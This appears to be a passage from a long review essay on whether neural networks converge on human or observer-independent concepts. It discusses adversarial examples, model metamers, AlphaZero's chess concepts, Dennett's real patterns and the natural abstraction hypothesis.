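Agreement rises with size at the rate b when there is no overlap in training data, and at the rate b + d when the overlap is complete. If shared data explains the trend, b should be close to zero and d positive. If networks converge on the world, b should be positive and d negative, because the advantage of overlapping data should shrink as networks grow.

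Repeating the experiment with different architectures would show how much of the agreement depends on design. To limit the effect of selection, researchers would have to choose the architectures without using human-labelled benchmarks and report every training run, including failures. They could extend the experiment to human concepts by adding networks trained on people's own photographs and asking people which of the test places are alike. If only the networks trained on those photographs came to match people's judgements as they grew larger, the likely reason would be the choices that photographers make. A first version need not be enormous, since 10 million images per network were enough for Raugel and colleagues to detect the effect of image type.

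## Features that capable models use and people do not

A network trained only on people's photographs can learn patterns in them that no photographer noticed. Similarity scores can easily miss these patterns because each score summarises a whole representation. Researchers can look for them more directly by altering a network's inputs or by examining a system that outperforms every person at its task.

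### Clear concepts, then alien ones

Olah conjectured that networks' concepts get clearer up to about human ability and then become alien. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a reader asked him where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, would fall on this curve. Olah guessed that it must have abstractions human players lack, but hoped people could still learn them.

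*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a bleaker view, associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI systems' concepts get more alien as the systems become more powerful.

Deciding between these views requires a series of systems that range from weak to superhuman on one task. If Olah is right, human concepts should become easier to find in systems up to human level and harder to find after that, and whatever replaces them should improve performance. The conjecture would be less plausible if human concepts kept getting easier to find far beyond human level, or if weak systems already relied heavily on features people cannot grasp. A decline alone would not confirm the conjecture, because a concept also becomes harder to find when a system stores it in a different form. For example, image classifiers above 70% accuracy match the brain less well as their accuracy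 rises, but this doesn't show that the best classifiers gained new concepts.

### Patterns too faint to see

Adversarial examples are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the alterations often change patterns that people can't see but that help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

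"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

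An invented example shows how a feature can be useful but fragile. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel is on average 0.03 brighter than normal in cat pictures and 0.03 darker in dog pictures. A single pixel is a poor guide to which animal is shown, but the sum of all the pixels' differences from normal averages +300 for cats and −300 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel by just 0.06 changes the sum for a typical cat picture from +300 to −300.

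To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until a standard classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

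One version used new classes chosen at random, which made the visible content almost useless for predicting the label. Another used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. Visible content is then misleading, because a network that learns to call dog shapes "cat" will get ordinary dogs wrong.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
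| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the best evidence, since anything the network learned from the visible content should have lowered its score. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also carry a little visible information, though this accounts for only a small part of the accuracy.

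The faint patterns therefore carry over to new photographs and aren't just noise that one network memorised. They may still come more from how the photographs were made than from the animals in them, since cameras or image compression could leave traces that happen to differ between classes. The experiment would not distinguish these from traces of fur.

Not every adversarial example reveals a feature that models use and people do not. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that are no use for training a new network to classify anything. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. If so, a network could be easy to fool even if people use every one of its features. That account would still have to explain why a new network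 can learn from the alterations alone in some adversarial examples.

The boundary between human and non-human features may not be sharp. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most images.

These features recur across networks, which matters for the question of convergence. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs and training examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled image set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that learned most from this set. So networks can agree with each other by relying on the same patterns that people miss, and this may explain some of the similarity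 between image models.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained on it in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. They conclude that getting networks to use features that make sense to people will require building human preferences into training.

The experiment shows that patterns invisible to people matter in classifiers that are far from superhuman, which is some evidence against the idea of a phase in which networks' concepts are mostly clear and human-like. It can't show whether reliance on these patterns grows with scale, because it doesn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same network.

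### Pictures that only one network recognises

An adversarial change alters a network's answer but not a person's. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did the reverse. They kept a network's internal response the same and checked whether people could still tell what the picture showed. The method works on one layer at a time:

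1. Feed the network a photograph and record the layer's numbers.
2. Start again from an image of random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step until the layer produces nearly the same numbers as it did for the photograph.

A *model metamer* is an image generated to produce the same activations as a photograph at one layer of a network. Later layers then respond as they did to the photograph, so the network gives the same answer. If the network discards only details that people also ignore, people should recognise the object too.

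People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original photograph. For metamers from the last layers, people's accuracy was close to chance with all ten standard image models in the main tests. Many of these pictures looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and two speech networks whose metamers people heard as noise.

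Five of the ten image models had trained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet collection, but people recognised their late metamers no better. Large datasets do help networks classify unusual pictures such as silhouettes. Across 26 models, however, the models that classified them better did not have more recognisable metamers (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks, neither significant). Three of the models had ranked in the top four on a benchmark of neural prediction, so a good match to the brain did not guarantee recognisable metamers either.

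Feather and colleagues then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various image models, people were best at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised. Much of what these metamers reveal is therefore specific to one network, unlike the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which many networks use. This is evidence against full convergence between models as much as against convergence with people.

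Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, both to people and to other networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiarities. Even then, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than ordinary photographs. Among adversarially trained networks alone, how hard a network was to fool did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

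These results are compatible with high similarity scores, because two networks could group every ordinary photograph in the same way and still respond differently to noise. A search that starts from noise can end at pictures unlike anything in the training data, where training has not forced networks to respond alike. In a comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan draws a more sceptical conclusion from a related technique, which searches for the picture that most strongly activates a neuron. If the search is wide enough, the picture is unrecognisable. Filan takes this to mean that researchers don't really know what the neuron represents, even if it seems to respond to a familiar concept.

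People might also have individual peculiarities of this kind. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal responses. They doubt that such peculiarities are inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

### Human concepts in a system that never saw a human game

The image models in these experiments learned from photographs taken by people and mostly did not exceed human ability by much. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and beats the best human players. If it has human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from human games.

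In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for chess concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. They computed each concept's value in about 100,000 positions from human games, then fitted linear *probes* to predict that value from a layer's vector, with a penalty that favours using few of the vector's numbers. They did this for every layer at many points in training and scored the probes on new positions. As baselines, they used probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

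Many human chess concepts were hard to recover from AlphaZero until about 32,000 training steps and then became much easier. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. By 128,000 steps, these values had settled close to those in chess textbooks. This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without human examples. However, people and AlphaZero play by the same rules, which may make some concepts, such as the value of a queen, hard to avoid.

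Some results fit Olah's prediction. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation first matched one measure of threats better and then worse. After about 100,000 training steps, a measure of material also became harder to predict from the later layers. But both measures come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with evaluation rules written by programmers. AlphaZero may simply have learned a better measure of threats than Stockfish's formula, one that a grandmaster might well agree with.

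Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. However, this decline is across the layers of one network, not across networks of increasing strength. The later layers produce the move, so they may just drop information that is no longer needed.

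Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained. Some may represent concepts that people don't use, but the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that any do.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero did not always produce the same opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave the other reply 86% to 89%. Systems that play far above human level can therefore still prefer different moves when the options are equally good.

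### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probing can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new ones in four steps:

1. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. For a given position, take the line of play it prefers and some worse ones. Find a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which v · z is higher along the preferred line, where z is one layer's vector for a position. The vector v is a candidate concept.
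2. **Collect examples.** Find other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a worse one.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** Train an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that rarely picks the right moves in these positions, on some of the examples. Keep the concept if that version improves on the rest.
4. **Check that it is new.** Feed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and find the main directions in which each set varies. Keep the concept if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct it better.

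The teaching check removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. The novelty check is indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, because it shows only that the concept fits positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games. Grandmasters may know an idea that they seldom get to use.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

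| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The study had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who routinely look for unobvious moves. One could test it by giving other grandmasters equally surprising AlphaZero puzzles with no concept in common.

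The examples suggest why the ideas were hard to find. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and bishop and still come out ahead. Each part of the plan is familiar to strong players, but the combination goes against their usual principles. A grandmaster called another plan from the same concept useful but "not natural".

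If grandmasters can learn a concept from a handful of examples, it was unfamiliar to people but still learnable by them. That fits Olah's guess about AlphaGo Zero. The result is weak evidence about AlphaZero's concepts in general, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn and then taught them to some of the best players in the world. The study can't show how many useful concepts the grandmasters would have failed to learn.

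Choosing AlphaZero's move also doesn't prove that a grandmaster has acquired AlphaZero's concept. The grandmaster may have found a different rule that gives the same answer in these puzzles. An odd-one-out test like the one used for THINGS could help distinguish these possibilities. If grandmasters grouped new positions as AlphaZero's vector does, including positions whose best moves look nothing alike, they would more plausibly share the concept.

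Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because centuries of recorded games show what people already know and ratings measure playing strength precisely. They think new concepts are harder to validate at the frontiers of science and medicine. For example, an unfamiliar direction in a model of proteins could be a discovery or a quirk of the training data, and researchers might need laboratory experiments to find out which.

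## Whether shared representations show observer-independent patterns

When a model contains an unfamiliar direction, checking whether other models share it seems like a good way to tell a discovery from a quirk. A pattern that several observers find independently is presumably in the world and not just in the observers. That inference requires an account of what it means for a pattern to be in the world, which philosophers were debating long before anyone compared neural networks.

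### A noisy bar code

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test based on compression. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six. It alternated ten black and ten white dots along each row to make five black bars, then added varying amounts of random noise.

In Dennett's view, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of that description. For example, listing every dot in a black-and-white image of 900 dots takes 900 bits, but a shorter message might be "alternate ten black and ten white, except at these dots".

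The saving depends on the noise. If each dot flips with probability p, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

| Frame | Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

In frame F, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the full list, so no pattern remains. Frame E passes the test only if its rule can be stated in fewer than 77 bits. An inefficient code can hide a real pattern. At 10% noise, for example, giving each of the 90 exceptions a ten-bit address would take 900 bits, as many as the full list.

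Whether two frames show the same pattern depends on how much error an observer accepts. An observer who needs an exact copy has to list the exceptions, so all the frames differ. One who accepts "bars with 25% noise" as a description will treat frames A and C as the same, and one who ignores noise can group B and D with them.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Suppose Jones predicts plain bars and is wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones calls noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but needs much longer to make each prediction. At even odds, Jones gains about 0.33 of a stake per bet and Brown 0.90. If Jones can place 100 bets while Brown places 30, Jones still earns more (33 stakes against 27). Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and the better choice depends on how much a wrong bet loses and how long each prediction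 takes.

Dennett thinks evolution and culture settled most of these trade-offs for people, which would explain why everyday concepts have so many exceptions. A network with far more memory and computation can use complicated patterns with few errors, so its representations might diverge from human concepts as it grows, without either being wrong.

Another of Dennett's examples shows that a capable observer may not need a real pattern. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to one fixed rule. Some groups of five "on" cells, called gliders, reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. A person can predict a glider's path at a glance, as long as nothing hits it. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rule to every cell and predict the whole grid correctly without using the idea of a glider. The fact that a pattern is real therefore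 doesn't guarantee that observers will converge on it, unless we add a further premise, such as that they all have limited resources and need to predict similar things.

A common objection is that the test is too generous, because there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise. Some philosophers have looked for a stricter one. Millhouse (2021) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and argues that a short program can do this when the pattern is well instantiated. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. A stricter test would count fewer patterns as real, but different learners could still learn different ones.

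### Summaries that matter at a distance

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people typically use.

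Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A *latent* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The first condition, *mediation*, means that once Λ is known, neither part provides any more information about the other. The second, *redundancy*, means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, and ε is a small allowance for error.

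For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the first and second 500 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Given the bias, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Either one can also be used to estimate the bias fairly well, since 500 rolls typically give the chance of a six to within about 2 percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell then consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them differently. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it, as long as his also makes the two parts independent. His latent then accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so it must contain any information that can be recovered from either part alone. Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent.

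The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

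This theorem is about translation, and the argument for convergence is less formal. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that connects the two parts, so Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use it to predict one part from the other.

### Which parts, and how far away?

Critics object that the definition depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both at position 1 or both at position −1. Their positions share one bit of information, but their midpoint and the distance between them share none, because the distance is always zero. Wentworth and Lorell assume that observers agree on the parts, and usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. That is a reasonable default, but physicists often find midpoints and distances more useful. The die example also depends on the division, since if the parts are two single rolls,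 the bias is no longer a natural latent, because one roll reveals very little about it.

Distance raises a similar difficulty. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Early theorems in this research programme described what remains at infinite distance, but most everyday concepts are useful only at intermediate distances. The 2025 theorem allows for finite errors, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

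The theorem also concerns only what information a latent contains, not how the latent encodes it. An encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but nobody can use it without the key. Similarly, Bob's latent might determine Alice's only through an impractically complicated calculation, and an input's nearest neighbours in his latent could be completely different from those in hers. Similarity scores therefore don't test the theorem directly. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the same observations, which fits image and language models poorly because one predicts pixels and the other predicts words.

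Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, so some concepts may have none. The number three is a difficult case because one cannot tell from any single chair in a room that there are three. In 2023, about two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, critics complained that there had been no major experiments. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks largely converge, but later work on calibration and gallery size makes that evidence less clear.

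### The tick and the bat

Nearly a century ago, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each organism lives in its own perceptual world, which he called its *Umwelt*. As Koepke and colleagues describe it, a tick lives among thermal gradients and a bat among echoes, and the two worlds may hardly overlap. They think a model's modality and training data likewise determine the structure it builds, and suspect that future evidence will favour von Uexküll's view over Plato's.

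One of their examples is a photograph of the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80. In a gallery of a million items, the language model's nearest caption described the front of the same model of car. An image model's nearest match may instead be a different car in the same pose. Both matches are sensible, but mutual kNN counts them as a disagreement.

Dennett's account can accommodate this. If someone rewrote one of his noisy frames in base-16 digits, each digit would cover four dots. The digits would not line up with bars ten dots wide, so a reader would probably not notice the pattern. Dennett concludes that creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that people miss, and that those patterns would have been there all along. Similarly, the make of a car and the side facing the camera are both facts about the photograph, whichever one a model uses to group it.

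Separate perceptual worlds are evidence against a single representation that every capable observer will reach, but not against observer-independent patterns. Anyone who holds a stronger version of the Umwelt view, on which there are no such patterns, would have to explain why different creatures succeed in acting on what they perceive. The warmth a tick senses and the echo a bat hears can come from the same deer. If neither signal depended on anything about the deer, it would be strange that the tick finds a meal and the bat avoids a collision.

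### Success without truth

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth. Its supporters usually argue that the success of science would otherwise be very hard to explain. The corresponding argument for networks is that models predict well and increasingly agree, so they are probably recovering the structure of reality.

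The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked convergent realism in 1981 by pointing to successful theories whose central entities turned out not to exist. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric and light as waves in an ether, and made accurate predictions with both theories. Networks can also succeed while being wrong about what exists. Their agreement adds little evidence that they are right if they share weaknesses, as the models of molecules seemed to when they represented unfamiliar structures alike but made poor predictions about them.

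Realists often reply that the successful parts of old theories survived, as temperature did when scientists abandoned caloric. Natural latents offer one explanation. The temperature of a gas can be measured from any of several separate portions of it, so any later theory that explains how those portions are related must also determine temperature, but it need not include a caloric fluid. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the two conditions to check which of their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. If the same reasoning applies to networks, they would be expected to converge on some quantities but not on the whole representation.

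### What is a shared representation about?

Even if networks converge on something real, it may be unclear what their representations stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* bases this objection on the disjunction problem. If a pattern appears for both lizards and green plants, it could stand for "lizard" and be wrong when it appears for plants, or it could stand for "lizard or green plant" and be right every time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed this problem for theories that explain what a mental state means by what causes it. Such theories also have to explain why a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog is about the dog and not the light reaching the eye, which also causes it.

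Similarity scores can't settle whether shared representations show observer-independent patterns, because they don't identify what the networks respond to. If most cats in a collection of photographs are on sofas, two networks may group the same pictures because both respond to cats, both respond to sofas, or one responds to cats and the other to sofas. All three cases could give the same score.

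One influential answer, *teleosemantics*, is that a state's meaning depends on its function, which classical versions trace to evolution. The philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate's brain states have no evolutionary history, so on the classical account they have no meaning. Neural networks didn't evolve either, but Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning and feedback, so a trained network's states could have meaning. Researchers would then need to study what a network does with a representation, for instance by taking the cat off the sofa and checking how later layers and the final answer change.

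The objection is strongest against the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality. It has less force against the more modest claim that they converge on a shared statistical model, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* acknowledges. The paper also treats the inflated scores of large networks as a practical case of the disjunction problem, but these are separate problems. Calibration can correct for chance agreement, but even perfect agreement after calibration would not settle whether the networks represent cats or sofas.

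Dennett would probably not expect every such question to have an answer. He describes two people who interpret a third person's beliefs differently and sometimes make different predictions. When they disagree, each is right some of the time, with no regularity that would help either improve. Dennett thinks both may have found real patterns and that there is no deeper fact about which interpreter is right. The cat and the sofa are an easier case, because an experiment can distinguish them.

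### Measurement settings as tolerances

Researchers who compare networks also choose how much error to accept. Larger neighbourhoods allow more disagreement about order, sparser galleries contain fewer close alternatives to confuse, and looser distance rules allow larger differences in length. All three choices affect the measured agreement. Image and language models agree much less on the ten nearest neighbours in a huge gallery than on the nearest 1%, and most of their agreement on links disappears when the lengths have to match closely.

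The settings alone could produce much the same result, so these scores do not establish that the models share a coarse pattern but differ in detail. Mutual kNN always reaches 1 when the neighbourhood includes the whole gallery, and stricter distance rules can only lower a score.

Eight photographs might show a Volvo, a Kia and two ferries, each from the front and the rear. An image model groups vehicles of the same kind first by which side faces the camera, while a language model groups them first by name.

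| Neighbours counted | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 |

When only the nearest neighbour is counted, the image model pairs the Volvo's rear with the Kia's rear, while the language model pairs it with the Volvo's front. When the three nearest are counted, both models pair it with the other three items. The two rows differ only in the number of neighbours counted.

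Now suppose the models have no private detail and order the three other cars at random. They would still agree completely on three neighbours, and would agree on the nearest one about a third of the time. A second image model can help tell the two cases apart, because the two image models should agree on the nearest neighbour if the detail is real, but no more than a third of the time if it is noise.

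Real image models agree with each other far more than with language models in large galleries, so noise can't be the whole explanation. This favours Dennett's view over the idea that the drop is only a limit of the measure. But the evidence is not conclusive, because image models also receive identical pixels and may pick up the same quirks of the pictures. The detail they share passes Dennett's test only if it helps predict something, such as where the headlights will be in a new photograph.

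The language model may also lack the information it needs to use the same detail. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing whether a system can turn a picture into text and then reconstruct the picture from the text alone. They doubt this would work with fewer than a thousand words. Whatever the reconstruction preserved would be a good place to look for structure that both kinds of model can share.

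"Shared outline, private detail" may also be too simple. Relative to the agreement between two image models, image and language models agree about as well within ImageNet classes as across classes, so the differences aren't confined to the detail. Brown's pattern refines Jones's, but when cars are grouped by name and by the side that faces the camera, neither grouping refines the other. A more tolerant measure only hides this conflict.

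Even where models agree, the patterns they share may depend on the observer. Koepke and colleagues point out that training on overlapping internet data would produce broad agreement of this kind anyway. Dennett notes that many people agree on astrology's patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others. By this standard, agreement between models is weak evidence of observer-independent patterns unless the shared grouping also predicts something new. The galaxy models provide better evidence than most because agreement was higher among models whose vectors contained more information about the galaxies' physical properties.

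The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a more direct test. Researchers could score each property by how many separate parts of the data reveal it, then check whether models with different inputs agree most about the highest-scoring properties. For example, many separate patches of a photograph reveal that it shows a ship, and the caption usually does too, but the caption may omit which way the ship is facing. The test would be most informative for properties that many parts of the data reveal but people rarely name, because habits of description could hardly explain agreement about those.
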